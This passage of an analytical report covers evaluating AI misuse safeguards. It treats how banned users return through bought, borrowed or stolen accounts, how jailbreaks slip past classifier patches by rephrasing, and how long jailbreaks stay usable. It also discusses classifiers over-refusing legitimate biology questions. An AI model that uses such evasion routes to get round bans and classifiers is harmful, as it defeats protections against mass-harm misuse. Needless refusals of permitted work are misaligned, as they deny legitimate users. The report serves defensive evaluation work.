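1. The developer hires testers who are good at getting through sign-up and identity checks. As in the main evaluation, it pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for success, and none of them owns shares in the company.
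2. It gives them the information and cash that the assumed attacker would have, which here means a budget of up to $30,000.
3. It bans them as it would ban any customer, and records their names, cards and devices in the usual way. The staff who enforce bans don't know that these are testers.
4. Each tester tries to regain equivalent access by lawful means. The clock stops when her new account works, but restarts if the developer recognises her and closes the account within, say, two weeks.
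5. The evaluator records her hours of effort, the days that pass, the money she spends and the number of failed attempts.
6. Each tester returns several times, because the second return may be quicker than the first if she has learnt how, or slower if she has used up her best option.
7. Experts adjust the results for illegal routes that the testers could not take.

The last step can change the result greatly. Testers can't use forged documents or stolen accounts, but someone planning mass harm is unlikely to be deterred by a possible fraud charge. Suppose the quickest lawful return takes nine hours, while fraud experts judge that one novice in five could get a working account illegally in two. The quickest tenth of attackers would then need at most two hours. This adjustment can lower the estimated cost of returning but never raise it, since an attacker can ignore any illegal route that is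 slower than the lawful ones. A developer that leaves it out will tend to overstate the value of its bans.

The result is a distribution of paired figures, showing the hours and money spent on each return. Both figures are needed because an attacker can often spend more of one to save the other.

Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of KYC measures, and that existing studies may already contain the information. A study of another platform is a fair substitute if that platform used similar checks and its banned users had as much reason to return. Someone who wants a social media account back may give up much sooner than someone halfway through building a weapon. The figures can also go out of date even if the checks stay the same. For example, if the market price of a verified account halves, the old estimate of the cost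 of returning may be too high.

### Adding the time to a red-team score

In the main evaluation, testers keep their accounts, and the developer uses this distribution to set how many hours to add to a tester's score each time the tester would have been banned.

Suppose a tester spends 40 hours getting a set of harmful requests answered, and incurs five would-be bans on the way. In the ban evaluation, ten people took 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 14, 20 and 36 hours to return. The average is 12 hours. The tenth percentile, which only the quickest tenth of attackers match or beat, is 4 hours. The tester's total is then

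with the average: 40 + (5 × 12) = 100 hours

with the cautious figure: 40 + (5 × 4) = 60 hours

A safety case should use the 60-hour figure, because the average depends heavily on the two slowest people, who account for 56 of the 120 hours. If the slowest had taken 96 hours instead of 36, the average would have risen to 18 hours and the tester's total to 130, although the quickest attackers would still get back in as fast. If the slowest had never got back in, the evaluator could not calculate an average, but the tenth percentile would still be 4 hours. The quick attackers also matter more because the slow ones are more likely to give up.

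Whether returning after a ban is assumed to take 4 hours or 12 makes a large difference relative to the time a jailbreak takes. In a public challenge against early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, four people got answers to all eight harmful questions. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says they spent an average of 50 hours. Five bans would add 40% to that time at 4 hours each and more than double it at 12 hours each.

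Multiplying 4 hours by five assumes that a person who returns quickly once will do so every time. If speed depended only on luck, independently after each ban, the chance of five returns in a row within 4 hours would be only one in 100,000, and 60 hours would be far too cautious. If it depends on skill or on knowing the right seller, about one attacker in ten would lose no more than 20 hours to five bans. The evaluator can test which is closer to the truth by having each tester return several times. Without that evidence, the evaluator should assume that attackers who return quickly once will keep doing so.

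Ten testers are also too few to find the tenth percentile reliably. There is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of them is as quick as the quickest tenth of attackers, and then even the lowest result is higher than the true tenth percentile. It takes 29 testers to bring that chance below 5%. The problem is smaller if the testers are more skilled than the assumed attacker, which is another reason to hire good ones.

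The developer should decide on the penalty before the main evaluation starts. The totals of 100 and 60 hours come from the same log, but a tester who expects to lose 12 hours per ban will behave more carefully than one who expects to lose 4. The more careful tester might send fewer requests a day or spend longer disguising them. If she had known that she would lose only 4 hours per ban, she might have finished in 25 hours with seven bans, for a total of 53. An evaluator who runs the test with the high penalty and substitutes the low one afterwards will therefore tend to overstate the evasion cost.

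Would-be bans should also match the developer's actual bans in number and timing. If planted accounts show that the developer completes only half the bans its rules call for, the five bans in the example become two or three, and the cautious total falls to about 50 hours. If a real review takes a week, the tester should hear about her ban a week later and keep any answers she collects in the meantime.

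### When an attacker can buy access

A banned user may be able to pay someone else for access. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract its models' capabilities. Such companies buy access from commercial resellers. When Anthropic bans one of a reseller's accounts, another replaces it, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

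OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a similar effort to extract the hidden reasoning its models use to work through a task. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July 2026. It had linked 15,000 users to the activity by 28 July, when it says it stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a core part of the campaign to people working for Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, but published no technical evidence for this. The 4,000 users averaged four prompts each over the two days, so even if a classifier had flagged every prompt, a rule that bans an account at its tenth flag would have missed at least 60% of those users.

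These operators had far more money and staff than a novice, so the number of accounts they ran doesn't show what he could do alone. But he might be able to buy from the same kind of seller. A ban would then be only a minor setback for him, because the seller would have to replace the account. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* notes that grey-market sellers of AI access may provide customer support when a developer shuts an account down.

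However, bought access is not always equivalent. Okta also warns that sellers who relay requests can read them, which gives someone asking about pathogens good reason to worry. It adds that some sellers advertise a leading model but deliver a cheaper one. That could make the answers less useful, so testers or experts should check which model a purchase provides.

Clymer and colleagues measure bans only by the time they add, and their uplift model doesn't account for money separately. An evaluator could convert money into hours at an hourly wage, but this can make the safeguard look more effective than it is. Suppose an account costs $200 and takes one hour to buy. Five purchases cost $1,000 and take five hours. At $25 an hour, the $1,000 becomes another 40 hours, which brings the tester's total to 85. But an attacker with $30,000 in savings can pay without working those 40 hours, so his total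 is 45 hours, which is lower than the cautious figure of 60.

It is safer to treat money as a limit on what the attacker can do. While he can afford to buy accounts, each ban delays him only by the time a purchase takes. When the money runs out, he falls back on the slower route. He can afford all five replacements at up to $6,000 each. At $10,000 each, he can buy three and has to make the other two returns himself, which gives 40 + (3 × 1) + (2 × 4) = 51 hours. Assuming he can spend the whole budget on accounts is cautious, because in practice he also needs money for equipment and perhaps for jailbreaks.

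Market prices are useful only with a description of what they buy. An account with a confirmed email address, an account that has passed an identity check and a share of someone else's account are different products, and only some of them may give access to the capability in question. Fraud by sellers also raises the real cost. If only one purchase in three works, the $200 account costs $600 on average and takes three times as long to obtain. Tracking prices over time also helps to show whether a new check has had any effect. If OpenAI's limit on accounts per card and device makes replacement accounts scarce, their price should rise.

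Attackers may also steal or borrow access. A friend who lends a login doesn't ask for identity documents, and a thief who uses a company's API key benefits from the checks the company already passed. A ban evaluation that tests only the opening of new accounts would miss both routes. Testers can lawfully try borrowing access, but not stealing it.

A banned person can also return to a model through another company's product. Many businesses build a developer's model into their own software, and the developer may see only the business's account, not the person typing. The cost of returning this way depends on the business's sign-up checks. Anthropic found fraudulent accounts on third-party cloud platforms as well as on its own service. From 20 November 2026, OpenAI's usage policies will require intermediaries to get approval, according to 机器之心. Approval would help with bans only if it obliges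 intermediaries to identify their users and to act on the developer's list of banned people.

### Returns that the developer doesn't notice

A new account is of little use to a banned user if the developer soon recognises him and closes it. How long the account lasts depends on how well the developer detects banned users who return.

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account over violent content, and the company banned the account after human review. In February 2026, according to the authorities, the 18-year-old account holder killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI's vice president of global policy acknowledged in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the killer had used a second account (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had a system for identifying people who returned after a ban for violent activity, but the company discovered the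 second account only after the killer's name became public.

OpenAI and the victims' families disagree about how hard it was to return. According to Futurism, OpenAI describes the second account as an evasion of its safeguards, while the families' lawsuits allege that the company's customer service tells banned users they can open a new account with the same email address after 30 days. The families' lawyers also say, according to Digital Journal, that OpenAI tells users they can return immediately with a different address. If that is right, a banned user could return with a few minutes of effort, without waiting 30 days.

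Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reported in April that the contents of the second account were still not publicly known, so it is unclear whether the account helped the killer. OpenAI found the account once it had a name, which suggests that its records already connected the two somehow, and that the automated system either didn't use the connection or rated it too weak.

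One case can't show how often people return unnoticed. The ban evaluation can help estimate this, because its testers are also banned people who come back. Suppose a developer's system identifies 30 returning users for every 1,000 bans and recognises 8 of 20 returning testers, or 40%. The real number of returns is then probably closer to 75 per 1,000 bans, assuming real users are as hard to recognise as the testers. If the testers are better at hiding, 75 is too high.

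Developers catch some users who return after a ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes one such return, by an influence operation that probably originated in Russia. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to improve its detection of repeat offenders, and meadowlakeNOW reports that it also promised the Canadian government a report on new systems for identifying them. The most useful figure in that report would be the share of planted returns that OpenAI catches, before and after the changes.

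### Deterrence

Some banned users could return but decide not to. A novice could be deterred by the risk that a new application will draw suspicion, or that the developer will report him to the authorities. A time score can't capture this, because a tester who is paid to come back has no reason to fear the police. The uplift model treats time as the only factor, so it leaves out deterrence and errs on the cautious side by making bans look less effective than they are.

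A developer that wants to claim more would need evidence that banned users stay away. Having no known returns is weak evidence, since some people will have come back unnoticed. The threat of a police report deters people only if they believe the developer will make one. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the first account but didn't tell the police, because it saw no credible and imminent planning. O'Leary wrote that under its revised criteria the company would now refer such an account to the police. The reasons for the original decision are still contested. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports an allegation, which OpenAI denies, that executives responsible for public relations overruled the safety team's recommendation to alert the police.

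### Honest customers and vetted access

Stricter checks also burden people who have done nothing wrong. In November 2026, ChatGPT users complained of a wave of sudden bans. *Пользователи ChatGPT жалуются на внезапные блокировки аккаунтов без предупреждения* (2026) reports that one user said OpenAI had blocked his account over a supposed link to one it had closed earlier, and rejected his appeal in about an hour. Nobody has verified these complaints, and OpenAI has not said how many people lost access or how many bans were mistakes. In an earlier case described by 机器之心, OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored the account after 11 days.

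A ban evaluation should include honest applicants, including some with old documents, shared devices or names the service may have trouble matching. The evaluator can record how many pass, how long they take and how many give up. The loss of privacy is harder to measure. An identity check links a person's legal name to conversations that may cover health, politics or work, and a leak could expose both. People with good reasons to stay anonymous may stop using the service even if the check works perfectly.

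Developers can limit these drawbacks by reserving the strictest checks for the most dangerous capabilities. Clymer and colleagues give the example of university virologists, who could use capabilities that the developer withholds from everyone else if they pass a KYC check and follow the rules. A student who wants help with an essay then doesn't need to hand over a passport. If the developer bans him and he opens another account, he regains only the restricted service. OpenAI applies the same logic in its plan to offer Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers first.

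Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a programme that gives some users with a legitimate business need access to models whose answers the company's real-time classifiers don't restrict. Staff vet these users by hand, checking whether the organisation is legitimate, follows Anthropic's policies and protects its information well. A banned user should find this access much harder to regain than an ordinary account, because they would have to find another approved organisation or get a new one through the vetting.

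However, someone who steals a key from a vetted organisation gains more than ordinary access, because the organisation is exempt from the classifiers. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for leaked keys, and especially for markets in keys from exempt organisations. It thinks an attacker is unlikely to get sustained help by exploiting these exemptions.

An evaluator can test that judgement by submitting applications from invented organisations, with one senior person at the developer informed, and recording how many are approved and how many hours each takes to prepare. The evaluator can also have a vetted partner report a key as stolen and measure how long it keeps working. If it still works three days later, a thief has three days of access without classifiers, even if the original vetting was thorough.

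## Testing whether a patch closes a jailbreak

A banned user who gets back in will probably try his old jailbreak first. If the developer has patched it well, the user has to search for a new one, but if the patch blocks little more than his exact wording, he may get past it in an hour by rephrasing the prompt.

Whether a patch also blocks rephrased versions of a jailbreak can matter as much as how fast the developer patches. On the 90-answer path with a one-day window, an attacker needs 30 jailbreaks. If each takes 40 hours to find and every patch holds, he needs 1,200 hours. If an hour of rephrasing gets him past half of the patches, he has to find only about 15 new jailbreaks, and his total falls to about 615 hours. If rephrasing gets him past nine patches in ten, he needs about 150 hours. In all three cases, the developer could truthfully report that it patches every jailbreak within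 a day.

An evaluator should therefore ask four questions about a patch:

- Does it stop the prompt that someone reported?
- Does it stop close variants of that prompt?
- Does it stop a determined attacker who notices the change and adapts?
- Does it block legitimate users, or reopen holes that earlier patches closed?

### The reported prompt

The developer can check the reported prompt in minutes by sending it again, and should do so many times because a model's answers vary between runs. If the system blocks the prompt 50 times out of 50, the prompt's true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who keeps retrying would need about 17 attempts per answer on average. After 300 blocks in a row, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

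For jailbreaks of AI agents, counting completed tasks is more informative than counting single answers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the company took the best universal jailbreak from its automated red-teaming and tested it on CyberGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the attack hardly reduced its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks, and this fell to 0% after OpenAI added further mitigations.

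The result is good evidence that OpenAI closed this attack. It is much weaker evidence that the system became harder to jailbreak, because any test built from successful attacks favours the new version. Suppose two versions of a classifier each miss 10% of jailbreak prompts, independently and at random. Out of 1,000 prompts, the old version misses 100, and the new version blocks about 90 of those. The block rate on this test rises from 0% to about 90%, even though the new version also misses about 100 of the original 1,000 prompts, including about 90 that the old version caught.

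The same problem affects comparisons between models. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attacker models instructed to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the earlier models to score lower. If the 91.5% comes from such prompts, part of the gap reflects how they were chosen.

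### Turning one example into a patch

A classifier trained on a single jailbreak may learn only its wording. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a method that later tests build on. It proposes that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole class after seeing a few examples, since no known defence resists every attack.

Their method uses a language model to write more examples. Given an observed jailbreak, the model summarises the strategy and writes a prompt in the same style for a different harmful request. The researchers call this jailbreak proliferation and ran it 1,000 times for each family of attack.

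They tested six families. In some, a second model rewrites a prompt or steers a conversation until the target gives in. Others bury the request inside another task, put it in code, give the target new rules, or show it many examples of bad behaviour. The researchers ran these attacks against three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B), each protected by the same input classifier. They compared five defences:

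- retraining the input classifier on the observed and generated jailbreaks;
- filters that look for patterns in the text;
- a simpler classifier that works on numerical summaries of prompts;
- showing the input classifier the most similar known jailbreaks each time it judges a prompt;
- adding a protective instruction to the end of each user's prompt.

Retraining worked best. With one example from each attack family, it cut the success rate more than 240-fold for new attacks that used the same strategies to ask for different harmful things. It cut the success rate more than 15-fold for variants the defence had not seen, such as a family using a different code.

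The average cut in success rate was 99.6% for the same kind of attack and 93.6% for variants, so the share of the original success rate that remained was 16 times as large for variants (6.4%, compared with 0.4%). The pattern filters also cut the success rate of the same kind of attack more than 15-fold after one example, but they did considerably worse on variants, with an even larger drop in performance. An evaluator who tested only the same kind of attack would overrate them.

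The retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks across both kinds of test when the researchers used no generated examples, compared with about 1.3% when they used all 1,000 attempts per family. Using the strongest model to write the examples instead of the weakest reduced attack success by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady from one model to the next. Two developers that say they retrain on generated variants may therefore get very different levels of protection.

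The study has two limitations as a guide to real patches. Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance, so nobody probed the patched classifier for weaknesses. They warn that attackers who know the method may design attacks that exploit it. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak after the model has answered, so the results don't apply to jailbreaks that nobody notices.

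Companies now use similar methods in production. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail from the security company Sangfor, whose staff collect new techniques from customers, internal exercises, research papers and security forums. They write a description of each technique and attach at least 30 examples. One AI agent generates training data from this material, and another uses the same material to screen that data. If the staff have misunderstood the technique, the screening is therefore unlikely to reveal it. The variants used to test the finished patch should come from someone who has not seen the description or examples.

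### Testing on later attacks

Attacks written by people are a harder test than generated variants. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report describes a test on about 16,000 prompts from a previous exercise with outside red-teamers. Anthropic split the prompts in half by time stamp, generated variations on the earlier half, and trained a classifier on the result. On the later half, the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

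Splitting the prompts by date gives a stronger test than splitting them at random. A tester who finds a promising trick might send 40 slightly different versions of it in one afternoon. A random split would put about 20 of them in each half, so the classifier would train on near-copies of its test prompts. A split by date usually keeps all 40 on the same side. It also matches the developer's situation more closely, because developers can train a patch only on attacks that have already happened.

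But the later half still isn't a live attack on the patched classifier. The people who wrote those prompts were attacking the old system, so they couldn't see which prompts the patched classifier would block and try something else. The 0.53% is therefore the share of attacks aimed at the old system that would also beat the patched one, which may be far below the success rate of someone attacking the patched one directly.

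With about 8,000 prompts in the later half, the success rates correspond to roughly 880 successful attacks before retraining and 42 after. Those 42 may be unrelated chance successes that an attacker would have trouble repeating, or they may all use one new universal jailbreak, which would let the next attacker get every question answered even though the overall rate is only 0.53%. The evaluator should group the remaining successes by method and test whether each method works on other requests.

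Evaluators can also split the data by holding out an entire type of jailbreak. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) trains classifiers on the other types and puts every example of the held-out type in the test set. This avoids the near-copies that can appear on both sides of a split by date when a tester uses the same trick for weeks. It is also a harder test than checking whether a patch closes the reported jailbreak, because the classifier has seen no examples of the type. Patches should pass this test if the developer expects them to protect against unreported attacks, but they need not if the developer claims only to fix known jailbreaks quickly.

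### An attacker who adapts

The best way to test a patch against adapting attackers is to hire people to attack the patched system. They should know that it has changed and have enough time to try several approaches. The evaluator records how many hours pass before they again have a jailbreak that works across the set of harmful requests.

Suppose the original finder spent 40 hours on his jailbreak and needs another three to repair it after the patch. The patch delays him by only three hours, even if it blocks 99% of generated variants. If testers who have never seen the jailbreak need 45 hours to break the patched system, the patch also does little to slow newcomers, who would have needed about 40 hours without it.

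Measuring the hours an expert needs to jailbreak a model can reveal improvements that a pass-or-fail test would miss. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. The institute also found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, so both models would have failed a pass-or-fail test. However, the comparison is between whole models, so it can't show how much of the difference came from patching.

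Automated attackers make such tests easier to repeat. For Astra, OpenAI used attackers that respond to the model's answers over several turns, and kept them separate from the attackers it had trained against. It reports results by the number of attempts allowed, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This measure is much stricter than the average success rate. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of working, the model resists 98% of attempts on average, but an attacker with 50 attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success.

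OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect it in production. The tests are useful for judging changes to the model's training, but a patch to a classifier would not affect their results. Testing that kind of patch requires attacks on the whole system.

### Legitimate users and older holes

A cut in attack success, like a catch rate for bans, means little without a measure of the harm to legitimate users. In Anthropic's test on the 16,000 prompts, the retrained classifier also blocked more harmless material. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the false positive rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thinks it can probably reduce the false positives by training on more examples of harmless advanced biology. After that retraining, an evaluator should measure attack success again, because those examples could also teach the classifier to let some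 attacks through.

Most customers never ask graduate-level biology questions, so a test on ordinary traffic may show almost no change in refusals. Peng and colleagues measured refusals on real ChatGPT conversations and found only a small increase for the retrained classifier. But moderation tools had already removed inappropriate conversations from that collection, and probably many borderline ones. The researchers had also used harmless prompts from the same collection for training, which they acknowledge may partly explain the good result. An evaluator should test on both ordinary traffic and requests from specialists whose work resembles misuse, and report the results separately.

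Small increases in refusals can also add up. If every nightly update blocks another 0.1% of harmless biology questions, nobody will notice the daily change, but after a month biologists will face about three more refusals per hundred questions. The developer should compare each patched version with a fixed older version as well as with the previous night's.

Unnecessary refusals can also fall from one model to the next. On harmless, low-risk biology requests, OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 avoided unnecessary refusals 69.6% of the time, GPT-5.5 91.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 98.9%. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of safe responses to the most severe biology requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. These figures cover the models' own behaviour without the classifiers around them. Publishing only one of the two measures would give a misleading picture of the change.

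Retraining a classifier to catch a new attack can also make it worse at catching an earlier one. Software engineers guard against this kind of problem with regression tests, which rerun old checks after every change. Before release, Anthropic ran its new classifiers on successful attacks from bounty testing of an early version. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the previous classifiers. For Astra, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression tests against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, along with new rounds of automated red-teaming.

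A patch can raise the total number of attacks blocked and still let through some that were blocked before. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 old attacks, and a patch raises the number blocked from 931 to 983. The patch might have blocked 52 more attacks and let none back through, or blocked 60 more and let eight back through. An attacker with a list of old jailbreaks needs only one of those eight. The developer should therefore list every old attack that the patch lets back through and block any universal ones before release.

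### Outside retests

Developers have an interest in finding that their own patches work, so it matters whether the people who found a jailbreak can attack the patched system. OpenAI's system cards from 2026 show how hard it can be to finish this retesting before a launch.

UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then made several changes, but the version it gave UK AISI for the retest had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify whether the final safeguards worked.

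OpenAI also says that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its separate campaigns with external red-teamers. This is encouraging, but OpenAI reported the result itself, and those attacks were different from UK AISI's. An evaluator should treat UK AISI's jailbreak as one that OpenAI says it addressed but nobody outside the company has confirmed as closed. The failed retest is not evidence that the fix failed.

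GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of testing in which UK AISI reported jailbreaks and OpenAI improved the system. In every round up to launch, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. These jailbreaks did not appear to reduce the model's performance on public benchmarks of offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI says that by launch it had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks reported, but that UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

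Each of those patches may have worked as intended and still delayed an expert only slightly, because an expert could find another jailbreak in hours. A novice would probably have taken far longer. Unlike a real attacker, UK AISI's testers could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the monitoring model's reasoning, and could immediately see how the classifiers labelled each attempt. They therefore probably needed less time than a real attacker would. But their repeated success is a good reason not to assume that a patch for one jailbreak closes the whole class.

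Four private organisations tested GPT-5.6 with similar access for more than a month. OpenAI reports that it mitigated all of their findings before launch. That is a weaker claim than saying the testers who found the jailbreaks tried again on the launch version and failed.

The configuration tested matters even without a technical fault. Anthropic warned that the classifiers in its public challenge differed from the ones it deployed. The production classifiers are smaller and have a lower target for false positives, so they may be easier to jailbreak than the challenge results suggest. A patch tested on a large research classifier could likewise be less effective when the developer transfers it to a smaller one.

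### A retest procedure

A full retest of an important patch could go as follows.

1. The developer records the exact model, classifiers, thresholds and settings that it plans to release, and gives the testers that version. An outsider checks the setup with a few prompts whose correct results are known in advance, which should reveal a configuration error before the testers waste their time.
2. The original finder sends the reported jailbreak many times. He then gets a fixed period, such as two days, to repair it, with a second bounty if he succeeds.
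3. Fresh testers attack the same version. Half of them receive a description of the old jailbreak and half don't, which shows how much knowledge of it still helps.
4. Someone outside the patching team writes or generates held-out variants, preferably with a different language model from the one that produced the training data. The evaluator reports success separately for new requests in the same style and for changes to the style itself.
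5. The developer reruns its whole library of old jailbreaks, several times each, and lists any that work again.
6. The old and new versions both process the same harmless traffic, including difficult requests from legitimate specialists. People check a sample of the newly blocked requests, since some may turn out to be real misuse.
7. After release, the testers repeat a sample of the attacks and harmless requests through ordinary customer accounts, covering the app, the programming interface and any cloud platforms that offer the model.

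A developer that updates its classifiers every 24 hours can't have people run all of these tests each time. It can automate the tests that use held-out variants, old jailbreaks and harmless traffic, run those on every patch, and have human testers check only a sample of patches. Someone outside the patching team should choose that sample at random, because the developer is likely to pick the patches it thinks are best.

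The results also go out of date as attackers change their methods. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that monitors incoming attacks and raises an alarm when they no longer resemble the known kinds. A developer could use the alarm to decide when to bring back the human testers, and could add the new attacks to the held-out set before anyone trains on them.

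## Measuring how long a jailbreak stays usable

Even an effective patch does nothing about the answers attackers collected before it was in place. Peng and colleagues propose rapid response, which Davies (2025) also favours in *Safeguards in 2025+*. With this approach, some jailbreaks will still work for a while, so a developer that relies on it needs to know how long.

### From first use to a working patch

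The table follows one invented jailbreak from its discovery to a confirmed patch.

| Stage | What ends it | Day | Where the date comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery by attackers | Someone has a jailbreak that works | 0 | Usually only the attacker knows |
| Discovery by the developer | A report or alert arrives | 12 | Inbox and alert logs |
| Triage | Staff reproduce the jailbreak and decide how urgent it is | 13 | Case record |
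| Fix | A new classifier or other change passes its tests | 14 | Training and test logs |
| Release | The change is live in every product that offers the model | 17 | Release logs for each product |
| Verification | Testers confirm on the live system that the jailbreak fails | 18 | Retest record |

The exposure window here is 17 days, from day 0 to the release. If the check on day 18 fails, the window is still open and the developer has to work on the fix again. The release counts as the end of the window only once it covers every product, because an attacker can move to any product that still runs the old classifier.

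A developer that measures from when the report arrives would record five days and miss the 12 before it. A jailbreak that the developer never discovers isn't logged, although it may stay usable the longest. As with time to ban, the average can therefore improve when detection gets worse.

The date a jailbreak first worked is rarely known, but an evaluator can put limits on it. The jailbreak can't have worked before the vulnerable version went live, and it must have worked by the first sign of its use, such as a forum post. The developer can often find an earlier sign by searching stored conversations for the same method, but only as far back as the records go. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company's monitoring of past traffic is subject to retention and privacy constraints. In September 2026, Anthropic let eligible customers use its Fable 5.1 model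 with no data retention until it has a new system ready that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, so a search of past traffic may find nothing from those customers.

The measurement also has to include jailbreaks that are still open when it ends. Suppose a developer closed four jailbreaks after 2, 3, 5 and 6 days, and a fifth has been open for 44 days. The four closed jailbreaks were open for an average of 4 days, but the average for all five is at least 12 days.

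### How fast a developer can respond

Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report gives some of the few published response times. Creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, but releasing it can take days. Anthropic says it can often fix vulnerabilities in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers. Fundamental flaws that need new defence techniques or system design changes take weeks to months.

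Training and evaluation therefore take at most two hours and 40 minutes, less than 2% of a six-day response, so a developer's claim about how fast it can retrain a classifier is little guide to how long a jailbreak stays usable. Anthropic's ranges are also what it expects to achieve, not a record of past cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish the number of jailbreaks found in each model, their severity and the time taken to fix them. Evaluators could then check such ranges against that data.

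Much of the variation comes from triage, because staff fix the jailbreaks they consider serious first. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks runs from 0 to 4. It combines how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. Staff can raise the resulting level, for example when no fix is likely soon, but can't lower it.

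On that scale, a public technique gets the maximum score for how easy it is to obtain, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Prioritizing the public technique makes sense if the reporter is the only person who has the confidential one, but the developer can't be sure of that. If someone else is quietly using it, a low score could leave it unpatched for longer.

The Frontier Model Forum has proposed a similar rating system for the whole industry. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the proposal is open for comment until 21 December, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

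For now, developers mostly grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of their findings and set the timetable for fixes themselves. An evaluator should report response times separately for each grade and have an outside expert regrade a sample of cases. Otherwise a developer could meet a 24-hour target for critical jailbreaks by grading very few jailbreaks as critical.

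A promise to act immediately also depends on what triggers it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock and, for the most severe jailbreaks, will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". If confirmation takes three days, the jailbreak could stay usable for longer than that without the company breaking this promise.

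### The chance that a jailbreak is open

An evaluator can combine the length of the window with how often new jailbreaks appear. The chance that at least one is open at a given moment is

1 − exp(−arrival rate × mean window)

Multiplying the arrival rate (new universal jailbreaks per day) by the mean window gives the average number open at once. With one arrival every 40 days and a mean window of six days, that average is 6 ÷ 40 = 0.15, so the chance that at least one is open is 1 − exp(−0.15), or about 14%.

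If the developer misses half of the jailbreaks and those stay usable for 60 days, the mean window becomes (6 + 60) ÷ 2 = 33 days. The average number open becomes 33 ÷ 40 = 0.825, and the chance that at least one is open rises to about 56%.

The unnoticed jailbreaks account for 30 of the 33 days. If the developer cut its response time for the noticed half from six days to one, the chance would fall only to 53%. If it instead closed the unnoticed ones after 30 days, the chance would fall to 36%. At this point, a developer should spend money on finding jailbreaks before trying to patch them faster.

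The formula assumes that jailbreaks arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the length of one window doesn't depend on how many other jailbreaks are open, and that the system has been running long enough to reach a steady state. Under these assumptions, the mean is the only feature of the window lengths that affects the result. For example, the result is the same whether half the windows last two days and half last ten, or all of them last six.

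Real jailbreaks often arrive in bunches, because one person's trick gives others ideas. If they always came in pairs, with one pair every 80 days, the average number open would still be 0.15, but the chance that any was open would be only 7%. But a burst of reports can overwhelm the people who do triage, which lengthens the windows just when more jailbreaks are open. A mean window measured in quiet months would underestimate the window during a burst.

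The 56% is the chance that somebody has a working jailbreak. The assumed attacker's chance may be lower, since jailbreaks often go unnoticed because their finders tell nobody. If he could get hold of only one in ten of the unnoticed ones, his chance of having an open jailbreak at a given moment would drop back to 14%. An evaluator who makes this reduction needs evidence for it, such as how hard it is to buy a jailbreak.

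An attacker who can wait is much more likely to find a working jailbreak than the chance at a single moment suggests. If an attempt lasts 60 days, a new jailbreak arrives every 40 days on average, and each stays open for six days, the chance that at least one is open at some point is 1 − exp(−66 ÷ 40), or 81%. On average, at least one would be open on about eight of the 60 days, enough for 25 answers at three a day. In the 56% case, at least one would be open on about 34 days, enough for 101 answers, which is more than the 90 needed for the whole path.

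### Anthropic's estimate of one day in five to ten

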